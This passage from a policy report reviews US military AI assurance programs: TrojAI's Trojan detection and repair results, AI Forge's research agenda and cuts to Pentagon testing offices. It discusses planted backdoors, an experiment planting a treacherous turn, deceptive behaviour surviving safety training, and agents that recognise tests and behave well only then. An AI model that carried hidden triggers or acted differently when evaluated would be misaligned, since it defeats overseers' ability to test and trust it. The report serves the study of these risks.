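| 17 | Nov. 2023 | Detect malicious Android apps | 0.99 | 0.99 |
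| 18 | Feb. 2024 | Detect malicious network traffic | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 19 | April 2024 | Large language models | – | 1.00 |

These are good scores for a problem that had hardly any literature in 2019. Reese and colleagues conclude that trigger inversion was "arguably the most successful approach", especially as models grew. The table only partly supports this, since weight analysis did as well or better in rounds 10, 11, 14, 17 and 18, while trigger inversion was clearly ahead in rounds 9 and 13. SRI's detector for the game-playing agents also appears under trigger inversion, although it doesn't reconstruct a trigger. It measures how an agent's decisions depend on its observations. For example, nearby lava makes a normal agent more likely to turn away, but may not have that effect on a poisoned one.

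The case for trigger inversion is stronger for large models. In a large network, an attacker can spread the change over so many weights that none of them looks odd, and weight analysis got worse as models grew. The two methods probably work best together. One of the teams suggested a quick check of the weights, followed by a slower search for the trigger in suspicious models.

The testers also found that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining detectors from a single team, although the improvement didn't always hold up on the third, secret set of models. This is some support for IARPA's practice of funding several approaches to the same problem.

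### Why good scores didn't transfer

A buyer would want a detector that works on models unlike those its developers have seen. The testers checked this by running detectors from each of rounds 2, 3 and 4 on models from the other two. Most did poorly outside their own round, even though the test was fairly easy because all three rounds involved image classification. One detector from the Arm team did well in round 3 but badly on the models from rounds 2 and 4. Purdue's group improved with practice, and some of its round 4 detectors also did well on round 2 and reasonably well on round 3.

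Moving from images to language was harder, and the teams had to do significant work to adapt each method. Later tests found that many detectors still worked well when a model's architecture changed but were very sensitive to details of its training, such as its length. One exception was SRI's detector for game-playing agents, which went from the simple game in round 14 to the varied one in round 16 without any adjustment and scored 0.98.

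Clean models can also behave as if they had Trojans. A classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may label anything on grass a cow. Nobody planted this flaw, but an attacker could exploit it like a planted Trojan, and a detector may well report it as one. Reese and colleagues call these cases "natural Trojans", and they caused false alarms throughout the program. This may be the most useful finding for AI safety in general, because a tool that finds accidental faults is valuable even when no attack is expected.

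### Large language models

The details of round 19 explain most of the apparent conflict between its perfect score and the final report's view that large language models are a security crisis and have made traditional detection obsolete.

Purdue's winning detector, BAIT, exploits the fact that a language model writes one word (or part of a word) at a time. If an attacker has trained the model to respond to a trigger with a fixed sentence, each word of that sentence makes the next one nearly certain. BAIT therefore tries every word in the vocabulary as the start of a reply and looks for a continuation to which the model assigns unusually high probability. It doesn't need to find the trigger, but it does depend on the attacker having chosen a fixed sentence. It would probably miss a model that writes subtly insecure code in response to a topic, because there are many ways to write insecure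 code.

The round had only 12 secret test models. If six of them had Trojans, random guessing would rank all six above the clean ones about once in 924 tries, so luck is a poor explanation for the result. But 12 models are too few to distinguish an excellent detector from a fairly good one. Purdue's researchers also tested BAIT on 125 models, most of which they had trained themselves, and got an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods.

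The testers then made the problem more realistic. In the original round, each trigger worked more than 95 percent of the time. An attacker who can try repeatedly doesn't need a trigger that reliable, so the testers took 12 models with less reliable triggers and ran the four detectors that had perfect scores. Results varied widely, and the worst were about as good as guessing. In an earlier question-answering round, though, the same change had reduced AUC by a median of less than 0.05.

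TrojAI was also limited in the size of the models it studied. The largest had 9 billion parameters, and companies now deploy far larger ones. Reese and colleagues list large frontier models, reasoning models and AI agents among the subjects the program didn't cover.

### Removing a Trojan

In 2022 IARPA extended TrojAI and added a second aim, to repair poisoned models. A large model is expensive, so its owner may not want to throw it away. NIST judged repairs with a measure called fidelity:

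fidelity = (share of successful attacks that the repair prevents) × (accuracy after repair ÷ accuracy before)

If a repair cut a trigger's success rate from 80 to 20 percent, it prevented three-quarters of the attacks that would have succeeded. If it also lowered the model's accuracy from 90 to 81 percent, the model kept nine-tenths of its accuracy. The repair's fidelity would be 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68.

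One of the best results for image classifiers came from SRI, which trained a network to compare a suspect model's internal activity with its activity on clean reference images and correct it when necessary. The final report gives the method's fidelity as 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another, compared with 0.52 for removing some of the weights. But SRI had 288 similar models to train on, half of them poisoned, and a buyer may not have any such models.

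Repairs to large language models were much less successful. The best entry on the leaderboard had a fidelity of 0.52, and triggers still worked about two-thirds of the time in the models it repaired. NIST's example software, which teams could use as a template, scored 0.45. Another entry cut the attack success rate to about 40 percent, but its models scored 25 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam with four options per question, which is what guessing would score. Reese and colleagues regard complete removal as unsolved. Even after a repair that seems to work, the owner can't be sure that the model is clean.

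### An attempt at a treacherous turn

TrojAI's testers also briefly studied an alignment question: whether ordinary training would produce a "treacherous turn." The philosopher Nick Bostrom used this phrase for an AI system that behaves well while its overseers can stop it and pursues other goals once they can't. The testers built simple simulated worlds in which an agent would gain from misbehaving when an observer was absent. Ordinary training didn't produce a treacherous turn in these worlds, but the testers could easily plant the behavior with the same methods they used for other Trojans.

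The failure to produce a treacherous turn is weak evidence about more capable systems, because the agents and their worlds were so simple. But it shows that an intelligence agency's program on tampering could include an experiment on models that acquire bad behavior without an attacker. This supports CNAS's claim that some methods serve both purposes. Reese and colleagues' review of earlier research also links the two problems. They cite work by Anthropic in which language models kept a planted deceptive behavior through standard safety training, and training against attacks sometimes taught the models to hide it better.

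### What happened to the results

According to Reese, the research teams finished in December 2024 after publishing just over 150 papers with the testers. He told SIGNAL Media that Britain's Alan Turing Institute, which wasn't part of the program, had used TrojAI's data to build a kind of firewall for AI agents. Reese was describing his own program, but his example is specific, and much of the data is public. NIST, a civilian agency, published it, which made the most reusable part of an intelligence program available to everyone else.

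There is less evidence that anyone uses the detectors in practice. Reese hoped for a commercial antivirus product for AI models, and for an independent body that would check models before the government bought them, much as Underwriters Laboratories checks electrical goods. At the time, he couldn't say whether any of the teams would start companies.

The final report is frank about what remains to be done. It asks for detectors that work across different tasks with little retuning, and for repair methods with provable guarantees. It also says "it feels that TrojAI is ending too soon", and that other programs at DARPA and IARPA will try to continue the work. Several programs now cover parts of this ground, or of Assured Autonomy's:

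- GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) was DARPA's program on defending AI models against deceptive inputs. It ran alongside TrojAI and has ended. By 2024, DARPA was passing its tools to the Pentagon's AI office.
- AIQ (Artificial Intelligence Quantified), which DARPA announced in 2024, looks for mathematical ways to predict and guarantee what an AI system can do. DARPA planned it as a program of about three years, so it should still be under way.
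- SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), from 2025, is meant to create a team that attacks military AI systems under realistic conditions to find their weaknesses. It is closer to operational testing than TrojAI was, and should also still be under way.
- CLARA is DARPA's newest program of the four. It combines machine learning with automated reasoning, whose steps people can check. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*, proposals were due in April 2026 and DARPA aimed to make awards within 120 days of announcing the program, so research should have begun by late 2026.
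- BENGAL, on the weaknesses of large language models, is IARPA's nearest successor to TrojAI. The agency gives 2026 as its starting year, which would make it a current program.

CLARA is the closest of these to Assured Autonomy. It is meant to produce open-source software, and its suggested uses include medical decisions and supply chains as well as military planning. It is small, with at most $2 million per project for 15 months of work and an optional nine more. An earlier DARPA program, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning, was a more direct sequel. Announced in 2022, it also combined neural networks with formal reasoning to make autonomous systems trustworthy. Lines of research at DARPA often continue because one person still cares about the problem, and in this case the program's first manager was Neema, who had run Assured Autonomy.

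BENGAL's status is less clear. Hansen (2024) reported that IARPA had chosen the research teams and that the two-year program began that year, which would put its end in 2026. Its scope also seems to have narrowed. Hansen listed four topics, one of which was detecting bias and encouraging diverse analytical perspectives. IARPA now lists only the other three. The agency may have dropped the topic because of the change of government, or earlier, while choosing teams in 2024.

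TrojAI was mainly about finding Trojans in finished models, and no program on the list has that as its main purpose. BENGAL covers corrupted sources, and SABER's attackers could plant Trojans, but both programs have a wider purpose. AI Forge, DARPA's joint program with NSF and CAISI, may take up some of the remaining problems.

### Three changes of president

The presidency changed hands in 2017, 2021 and 2025, but Assured Autonomy and TrojAI each went through only the change in January 2021, when both already had research teams under contract. DARPA announced Assured Autonomy after Trump took office in 2017, and TrojAI's research teams finished the month before he returned in 2025.

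Contracts are probably much of the reason the programs survived in 2021. A new administration can cancel a research award, as the Pentagon did at Harvard, but it has to decide to do so. If nobody in the new government has heard of a program, the work continues. That helps a doctoral student who needs four more years of salary, but the programs' survival doesn't show that the new government wanted the research.

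Decisions to start or extend programs are better evidence. IARPA started TrojAI under Trump and extended it under Biden in 2022. DARPA announced AIQ under Biden and asked for CLARA proposals under Trump, so it has chosen to begin assurance research under presidents of both parties. This supports the third premise of the argument for defense funding, that military missions create demand for assurance research. IARPA's record since 2025 is weaker, because none of the five programs it opened in April 2026 is aimed at assurance.

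CLARA may never face a similar test. If its teams began work in the late summer of 2026, even those that receive the optional nine months will finish in 2028, before the next president takes office in January 2029. A short program is less exposed to elections because it may end before the next one, which protects the individual awards but not the broader line of research.

How steady the funding has been depends on how broadly one defines AI assurance. DARPA has sponsored some kind of AI assurance research almost continuously since Assured Autonomy began. IARPA provided dedicated funding for the search for Trojans in finished models for about five years, then stopped, even though the people who had run the program were saying that the hardest part was unsolved. A student who joined TrojAI in 2020 could have completed a doctorate on its funding, but one who joined in 2023 would have needed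 another sponsor after two years.

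## AI Forge and the alignment questions a military sponsor asks

AI Forge is an obvious place for that student to look for a new sponsor. DARPA and NSF launched it in June 2026, working with CAISI, to pay universities for research on understanding, controlling and securing advanced AI models. Its topics are closer to alignment than most of what Assured Autonomy and TrojAI covered, so it is a good test of whether a military sponsor will fund work that is also needed for AI safety outside the military.

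### From the AI Action Plan to AI Forge

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, recommended that DARPA lead a research program on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, in collaboration with CAISI and NSF (archived in AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). Interpretability research tries to find out why a model behaves as it does. Control research tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and to keep people in charge as the systems become more capable.

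The White House gave a mainly military reason for the program. Engineers often can't explain why a model produced a particular answer, so they can't easily predict what it will do next. That makes advanced AI hard to use in defense, or anywhere else lives are at stake. The Federation of American Scientists had already published Kraprayoon's proposal that the White House plan make AI assurance and security a research priority, with a role for DARPA. AI Forge looks a lot like the consortium he described, though that doesn't prove the White House got the idea from him. Because the mandate comes from that plan, a later president could drop it without asking Congress.

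DARPA chose the research questions with the people who build and buy AI. In January 2026 it held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies, chief AI officers from more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies, and other officials. They agreed on 15 challenges, five for each subject. DARPA published the challenges in June in *AI Forge*, a report that serves as the program's research agenda. DARPA lists no universities or civil-society groups among the participants, although universities are to do all the research.

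This was a sensible way to find out what buyers need, and the companies probably know better than anyone where their models fail. But a company would naturally prefer tests that its own models can pass, and DARPA tells companies on its program page that AI Forge will let them expand their "national security credibility" and help shape how the next generation of AI systems is verified. Involving NSF and CAISI may limit this bias, since neither sells models or buys weapons.

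### Money, awards and schedule

DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information, invited each US university to describe its AI research in a single response. DARPA expected to fund several projects a year, each lasting up to a year and costing from $750,000 to $3 million or more. Nearly 130 universities replied. By August, GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, on the program's official site, listed 129 institutions, from MIT and Carnegie Mellon to the University of Central Arkansas.

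Riverside Research, a nonprofit, sends out the calls for proposals and negotiates the contracts. Each university may submit one five-page abstract per cycle, on one challenge. A governing council invites some teams to present their ideas at a "Pitch Day" and then picks the winners. The winners have 12 months to do the work and demonstrate the results to the council. In the first cycle a project could cost at most $1.5 million, including salaries and overhead but not cloud computing. GovSignals also lists 13 government sponsors, and all but NSF and CAISI are military or intelligence organizations.

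The first cycle had closed by August, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge*, but the site then showed no active projects or published results. DARPA's program page still listed no winners in October, so for now one can judge AI Forge only by its plans.

The Pentagon put AI Forge's total at $40 million in an October release on its new agreement with NSF. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted the release as *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, and MeriTalk's *Pentagon Plans Research Talent Exchange With DOE’s Genesis Mission* repeats the figure. The Pentagon didn't say how many years this covers or how much each agency pays. At $1.5 million each, $40 million would pay for 26 projects, or fewer if it also has to cover computing and administration. On the same day, the White House announced a package of science initiatives worth more than $6 billion, according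 to MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*.

Even if the sponsors spent all $40 million in one year, it would be about 0.02 percent of the Pentagon's 2026 research and testing budget. The social science that the department canceled in 2025 made up a similarly small share. The part of AI Forge that relies on NSF also depends on how much money Congress gives NSF.

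By November the sponsors had prepared a second cycle. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges, down from 15, and adds AI assurance to the original three subjects. One of the two assurance challenges, which DARPA had placed under interpretability in June, is to verify scientific results from AI systems that exceed human expertise. The other is to maintain a defensible case for trusting a system on a particular mission as conditions change, which sounds much like the "continual assurance" of Assured Autonomy. As of November 25, the site still said a schedule would be released on October 23.

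### Where the agenda overlaps with alignment research

Much of the June agenda overlaps with alignment research. DARPA names several problems that alignment researchers have worked on for years, uses the term "misalignment" for an agent whose learned goals diverge from its operator's intent, and warns against assuming that an agent is trustworthy.

Goal misspecification means the reward or training objective doesn't capture what people want. The surveillance drone that circles one parked column of tanks is an example.

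DARPA describes goal misgeneralization as a failure in which something a model learned works during training and then fails catastrophically in a new situation. Alignment researchers usually use the term more narrowly, for a model that keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal. Suppose a cargo drone trains at bases where the landing pad is always next to the fuel tanks, and then flies to a new base where the tanks are on the far side of the field. If it crashes on the way, it lacks the skill to fly there, but if it flies perfectly and lands by the tanks, it is pursuing the wrong goal. The second failure worries alignment researchers more, because a more skillful drone would only reach the wrong place more reliably. DARPA's definition covers both failures, so a team could answer the challenge and win money for work on ordinary lapses of skill.

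DARPA also worries about agents that learn to recognize when someone is testing them. Suppose an agent would break its instructions on 5 percent of real missions, but recognizes nine tests out of ten and behaves well in those. The testers will then see it fail at a rate of

0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005

or once in 200 tests. If they run 200 tests, there is a 37 percent chance that they won't see a single failure (0.995 to the power of 200). Running more tests of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. After 20,000 tests they would know the figure of 0.5 percent quite precisely, and it would still be too low by a factor of ten.

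Interpretability is useful for alignment, and one reason is that if a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, researchers may learn more by looking inside it. DARPA complains that many current methods only find correlations, and it wants evidence about causes. Suppose a group of artificial neurons in an image classifier is active whenever the classifier answers "ambulance". This correlation doesn't show that the neurons cause the answer, because they might be responding to something else that ambulances have in common, such as white paint. To test for a cause, a researcher can switch the neurons off and see whether the answer changes, then switch them on for a picture of a truck and see whether the classifier calls it an ambulance. DARPA wants methods like this to work on large models and to predict how a model will behave under stress.

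It also calls for automating the explanations, because experts can't examine every model by hand, but warns that an automated system could produce fluent explanations that are false. An officer who reads a convincing account of why a model flagged a truck may trust the model more than an officer who reads no explanation would.

The problem of judging systems that surpass human experts is probably the most central to alignment research. DARPA asks how anyone could check an AI system's scientific work when the system knows more than the people checking it, and mentions "scalable oversight", the alignment field's name for this problem. One approach is to have a second model review the work. Researchers could test the reviewer by planting 50 errors in papers that human experts understand well. If it finds 45 of them, it looks fairly reliable. But the errors that a very capable system makes or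 hides may be harder to find than planted ones, so the 90 percent detection rate might not hold for them. DARPA is right to ask researchers to test the evaluators as well as the systems, though nobody yet knows how to do that convincingly.

The agenda applies this question only to science, in fields such as chemistry, biology and AI research itself, and the second-cycle title keeps that limit. But a military sponsor faces a version of it too. If a model planned operations better than experienced officers could, the officers would have as much trouble checking its plans as chemists would have checking its chemistry, and they couldn't repeat a battle to test the plan.

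Still, the list is much better than one would expect if defense agencies cared only about immediate military performance. A university team could use the money to study goal misgeneralization or scalable oversight, and civilian researchers could probably use the results because open licensing is expected.

### A targeting aid that does what its operator wants

Throughout the June agenda, success means following human intent, usually the operator's. DARPA wants evidence that a model adheres to "operator intent" and stays predictable when that intent changes. The system in the following invented case meets this standard completely.

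An army headquarters uses software to suggest buildings to strike. A commander who wants to kill the members of an enemy supply unit has it list every house where one of them has slept in the past week and where it estimates a strike would kill no more than 20 civilians. In 1,000 trial cases, the software finds the right house 990 times, and its estimates of civilian deaths are close. It shows which images and phone records led it to each house, and researchers confirm that it relied on them. Enemy attempts to mislead it with false phone signals fail. It stays within its instructions, refers uncertain cases to an officer, and behaves the same way in the field as it did in testing.

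The software passes its tests for interpretability, control, robustness and assurance. Then it lists as a target a house where an army cook is staying with two families. The law of armed conflict forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and it would be very hard to argue that killing one cook justifies killing 15 civilians. Testers wouldn't have found this problem, because they only compared what the software did with what the commander wanted. Less reliable software might even have done less harm, since officers are more likely to check a list they distrust.

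DARPA could reply that this isn't a job for AI research. Armed forces have lawyers, rules of engagement and courts martial to deal with unlawful orders, and nobody expects a weapon to judge the person using it. A machine that overrules its commander on moral grounds would also be dangerous if its judgment were wrong. Like DARPA, many alignment researchers study how to get a system to do what its operator wants, and leave the question of what operators should want to politics and law.

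Civilian assurance research also leaves out whether the users' intentions are good. Help Net Security's *VERITAS project could change the way scientists secure AI* (2026) describes an NSF-funded project at the University of Illinois that will look for poisoned data and backdoored models in the AI systems that scientists use. Its leader, Anita Nikolich, wants those systems to be "documented, tested, and behaving as intended". She doesn't ask whether the scientists' intentions are good, and few people would think she should. The omission is more serious for a targeting aid because the operator intends to kill people.

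DARPA's reply also depends on lawyers having time to check. If the software suggests 300 houses a day and a lawyer needs five minutes for each, each day's review takes 25 hours. DARPA says that national-security systems will have to act faster than traditional human oversight allows, so this safeguard outside the software is likely to weaken as the software improves. AI Forge would be a good place to study the technical question of whether a system can reliably detect that an instruction may be unlawful and pass it to a lawyer before acting, but DARPA didn't include this question among the 15 challenges. One second-cycle challenge, "Enforce Authorized Bounds", might allow work on it if the people who authorize the bounds include legal limits.

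### Values, society and reasons not to deploy

A commander, a soldier, a lawyer, an ally and a civilian in the target area could want different things from the same system. DARPA mentions different "user roles", but mainly because they need different explanations. It doesn't ask whose wishes should prevail when they conflict, or whether people who aren't users should have any say. DARPA concludes by hoping for evidence that AI is aligned with "our national security interests". In DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), which announced the program, NSF's Erwin Gianchandani spoke somewhat more broadly of benefits for all Americans.

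The White House addressed the values of AI models in another part of the Action Plan. According to the copy in AGORA, it wanted the government to buy large language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias". It also asked CAISI to study whether Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points, and told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks. The administration has therefore already taken a position on whose values count, and AI Forge has no challenge under which a team could apply for money to reopen the question.

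On loss of control, DARPA wants to prepare for meaningful human control over future, more capable systems, and it considers the possibility that an automated scientist might go "rogue". The second cycle has a challenge on controlling AI systems that carry out research and development on their own. These subjects are important for alignment, but each involves a particular system, or group of systems, and an operator who wants to regain control of it.

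Society could also lose control gradually, without any AI system disobeying. Suppose two rival countries each have a system that recommends military responses, and each system does what its government wants. If both governments want to respond within minutes, the systems could lead them into a war that neither wanted. Better assurance on each side wouldn't prevent this, and might make it more likely if it led both governments to rely on the systems. The Senate Intelligence Committee's 2027 bill calls for research on this kind of escalation, but AI Forge's agenda doesn't include any.

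The agenda is also weak on reasons not to deploy a system. DARPA wants tests credible enough to support decisions about certification and use, and such tests can lead to a refusal. It also wants models to ask for help when the stakes are high and the task is beyond their abilities. But none of the challenges addresses which military tasks are unsuitable for AI, or how much evidence should be enough to stop a deployment.

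Continual learning means that a system keeps learning from new data while in use, which lets an enemy corrupt it gradually by feeding it bad data. DARPA describes this danger clearly, but in this case it starts from the position that the "operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks" and asks researchers to solve the security problems. DARPA may be right, but it hasn't shown this, and a research program is a good way to find out. A finding that no military system should learn in the field would be useful, but a team might hesitate to present it on Pitch Day.

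### Whether reliability research speeds up military adoption

Opponents of military AI object to AI Forge because they expect more reliable systems to lead the Pentagon to use more AI. They argue that it now holds back from some uses because it can't trust the systems. DARPA also expects wider use but regards it as an advantage. It hypothesizes that the research "can accelerate the adoption of AI innovations by industry and federal agencies". NSF says it designed the program on the same principle, and the White House gave much the same reason in the Action Plan.

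The usual reply is that the military will deploy AI anyway, so it had better be safe. There is plenty of evidence that it will. In its January 2026 strategy, the Department of War (2026) set up seven projects with "aggressive timelines" to speed up AI across the department. In a later release, the department said that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, would provide AI for its classified networks, and that more than 1.3 million of its people had used GenAI.mil in five months.

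One can make the disagreement more precise. Let N be the number of times the military uses a system in a year, p the share of uses in which it fails and causes serious harm, and q the share in which it works as intended but the intention itself is harmful. If the two kinds of harm don't overlap, then

harmful uses = N × (p + q)

Reliability research lowers p, probably raises N, and does not change q. Suppose that without the research, p is 4 percent and the military uses a system 2,500 times a year, and that with it, p is 2 percent and the military uses the system 3,000 times a year.

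| Share of uses with a harmful intention (q) | Harmful uses without the research | Harmful uses with the research |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 125 | 90 |
| 8% | 300 | 300 |
| 15% | 475 | 510 |

These numbers are invented, and they leave out any good the extra uses do, which the Pentagon would regard as the reason for having the system. But they help show that the disagreement is about how often American commanders order something wrong. Someone who thinks this is rare should welcome the research because it prevents accidents, while someone who thinks it is common has reason to oppose the research even if it works perfectly. Testing measures p, so more of it can't settle how often commanders give such orders.

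We also need to estimate how much of the growth in N the research itself causes. It probably causes very little in office work. More than a million people began using GenAI.mil without help from AI Forge, so the argument that deployment will happen anyway is convincing there. It is less convincing for tasks such as choosing targets or sending commands to weapons. If CNAS is right that these uses depend mainly on trust, reliability research could make them possible, and it would affect adoption most for the most dangerous uses.

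But the Pentagon may not wait for trust even there, since its strategy treats delay as the greater danger. On balance, the research seems easier to justify when it helps people find faults, such as hidden triggers or models that behave differently under test. A commander can ignore such findings, but they at least give someone a reason to say no. Work that only makes a targeting system faster or more obedient is harder to defend on safety grounds. AI Forge could fund either kind, and its choice of winners will show more about the program than its list of challenges does.

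### One-year projects and a six-monthly agenda

DARPA plans to revise the challenges every six months because the field changes quickly. This is reasonable for research on current models. TrojAI's teams spent much of the program's early years on image classifiers and then had to adapt to large language models. A one-year project is more likely to finish while the problem it addresses still matters.

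The first revision changed a lot. None of the nine second-cycle titles in GovSignals mentions training data, continual learning or groups of cooperating agents, each of which had its own challenge in June. The sponsors may have folded these subjects into broader ones, since "compromise and disruption" could include a planted Trojan. According to GovSignals, universities can submit revised ideas in later cycles if they fit the challenges at that time. A team whose proposal on poisoned training data wasn't selected would therefore have to work out whether the subject still fits one.

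This makes it hard to plan long research. Consider again the study of when a mathematical guarantee about a neural network survives retraining. The first year might go on defining the problem and finding that the obvious approaches fail, with little to demonstrate to a governing council. To continue for five years on AI Forge money alone, the team would have to win four more times. If its chance each time were two in three, which is generous for a contest, it would succeed about one time in five:

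(2/3)⁴ ≈ 0.20

A professor who takes on a doctoral student can't rely on that. She would need another source of money for the student's salary, and would probably use AI Forge for work that needs a lot of computing or access to a company's models. DARPA intends to provide both, and universities have trouble getting them elsewhere. The program may well suit long-term questions as a supplement to other funding, but it would be a poor sole sponsor.

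The Pentagon already funds longer work through its Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI), which pays for basic research by teams from several universities. ExecutiveGov's *DOW Picks 20 University Teams for $150M MURI Awards* reports that 20 teams won awards for fiscal 2026, averaging $7.5 million over five years. This comes to $1.5 million a year, the same as the limit for an AI Forge project, but for five times as long. Continued payment depends on progress and on Congress.

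One of these awards funds research close to assurance. *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation* (Ventsias, 2026) describes a team from Rutgers, Maryland, MIT and two other universities that will combine machine learning with logical rules and hopes to make AI more reliable when it decides under uncertainty. Maryland's part is worth up to $1.4 million, or about $280,000 a year. The NSF grant for VERITAS is similar per year, at $896,000 over three years. Each would pay for only a few people, but would keep a student or two working on the same question for most of a doctorate.

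MURI awards are hard to win, since the 20 teams came from 451 initial proposals. The research offices of the Army, Navy and Air Force fund the awards. If Congress accepts the 2027 request, these offices, which can pay for five-year projects, will get less money, while the agency that runs one-year projects will get more.

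## Testing offices inside a department that wants to deploy quickly

A university team working for AI Forge might discover that a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test. The team could publish the finding but couldn't stop the Pentagon from using the model. That would take someone inside the department who sees that the finding matters for a particular system and has the authority to delay that system. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) and the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) are responsible for much of this work. Since 2025, the Pentagon has cut DOT&E's staff by at least half and told CDAO to move faster.

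### What the two offices test, and whom they report to

In an operational test, ordinary soldiers, sailors or pilots use a new system. In a live fire test, the testers shoot at it to see whether it and its crew would survive. The armed services run most of these tests. DOT&E approves the test plans for programs on its oversight list, then judges and reports the results. Most of the AI it reviews is part of a weapon, such as the software that picks out targets for a missile. In December 2024 the Pentagon issued a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, so DOT&E had begun to adapt its methods before the cuts.

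Congress created DOT&E in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Army's Sergeant York antiaircraft gun did badly in tests. The Senate voted for it 91 to 5, according to an August 2026 letter from members of both Armed Services Committees that the Office of Senator Warren (2026) published. By law, the director reports directly to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress, so the officials who buy a weapon can't edit the director's evaluation of it. A major weapon program also can't go into full production until it completes operational testing. These rules protect the director from the armed services, but less so from the Secretary, who controls the office's staff.

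CDAO's testers have no such independence. They work for the office that spreads AI through the forces, and that office reports to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The office has built software for testing image classifiers and written guidance on testing for the rest of the department. In a trial the Pentagon described in January 2025, more than 200 clinicians and analysts tested language models for military medicine and recorded over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases. CDAO can find faults early, while a program is still choosing a model, but its testers answer to people whose success depends on adoption.

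### The order of May 2025

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to "immediately eliminate" any function that was redundant or not required by law. According to DefenseScoop, he limited the office to 15 military staff and 30 civilians, at most one of them a senior executive. The order also ended the office's contractor support. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Hegseth appointed Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, to run the office.

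Hegseth gave two reasons for cutting staff at the Pentagon's testing office. He said an internal review had found functions that affected the department's "ability to rapidly and effectively deploy the best systems to the warfighter", as quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He also expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025). The office's account was $349 million in 2025, so saving that much would have left it with about $49 million.

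The published figures for the staff cut differ because they cover different groups of people. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the reorganization in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

| Count | Before | Under the order | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff, according to a defense official | 94 | 45 | 52% |
| Civilians only, according to the same official | 82 | 30 | 63% |
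| Authorized civilian posts in GAO's table | 89 | 30 | 66% |
| Authorized civilian posts in the lawmakers' letter | 126 | 30 | 76% |

The lawmakers also attribute their figure of 126 to GAO, so it probably includes posts that GAO's table leaves out. By any of these counts, the office lost at least half its people.

It has since recovered a little, to 45 authorized civilian posts by January 2026, according to GAO. The space and strategic warfare group, which had fallen from 14 posts to three, was back up to nine. The land warfare group, once the largest with 19, had only five.

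The number of programs the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The office had about 3.0 programs per civilian post before the order, 5.8 just after it and 3.8 in January 2026. The average workload is therefore not much heavier than before the order, partly because the office no longer oversees 92 programs.

GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes. But the officers who assess individual programs told its auditors that they had more programs than before, programs in areas they didn't know, or both. They expected a greater risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. Loss of expertise is a particular problem when testing AI. An officer who has spent her career on radar may not know to ask where the training images came from when she assesses a drone that chooses its own targets.

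Stopping the contractor support also left the officers without access to the office's test data for about two months, because the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center, held the data. The officers lost some of the secure rooms where they could work on classified programs, too.

The services can avoid some of this oversight anyway. The "middle tier" of acquisition is a faster route for prototypes and nearly ready systems, and the law doesn't explicitly require DOT&E to oversee programs that use it. As of February 2026, only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts were on the office's list, according to the lawmakers' letter. Officers told GAO they worried that the services could use the route to avoid operational tests. AI changes quickly, so managers of AI programs have an obvious reason to choose a fast route even if nobody is trying to avoid testing.

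### How Congress responded

In June 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, urged Hegseth to reverse the order, which she said would lead to deaths. The Office of Senator Warren (2025) put the cuts at 74 percent of the staff and almost 80 percent of the budget. Section 904 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Secretary to request enough money each year for the office to carry out its legal duties. The next request, four months later, would have cut the office's account by two-thirds. The law ties the amount to the office's duties, which haven't shrunk, even if the Pentagon could argue that a smaller office needs less.

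When Congress passed the 2026 defense appropriation, it gave DOT&E 60 days to report on how the reorganization had affected testing. The office had not submitted the report by May, about a month after the deadline, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

By the end of July, the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website. The reports showed the public which weapons worked, and they were among the few sources where outside researchers could learn how military systems had performed in realistic tests. In their August letter, the lawmakers asked Hegseth to restore the reports and reverse the cuts.

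DOT&E's funding for 2026 was only about 4 percent lower than in 2025, but in January the office had half its former civilian posts. A researcher who looked only at the appropriation would have concluded that operational testing was well supported. GAO reported in June 2026 that DOT&E was analyzing its workforce and workload in response to questions from Congress, so the number of posts may change again.

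### Testing and responsible AI at the AI office

Changes to the testing staff at CDAO are harder to track. Several of the office's senior leaders and many of its technical specialists left in 2025, but GAO's audit covered only DOT&E and gives no count of the people at CDAO who still test AI or work on its responsible use. The office's new website also provides little information.

In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five principles for AI: it should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. CDAO later published a toolkit to help programs apply them. In a January 2026 memorandum, Hegseth redefined "Responsible AI" under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He told CDAO to set benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days and to bring all existing AI policy into line with the memorandum, in which he didn't mention the five principles.

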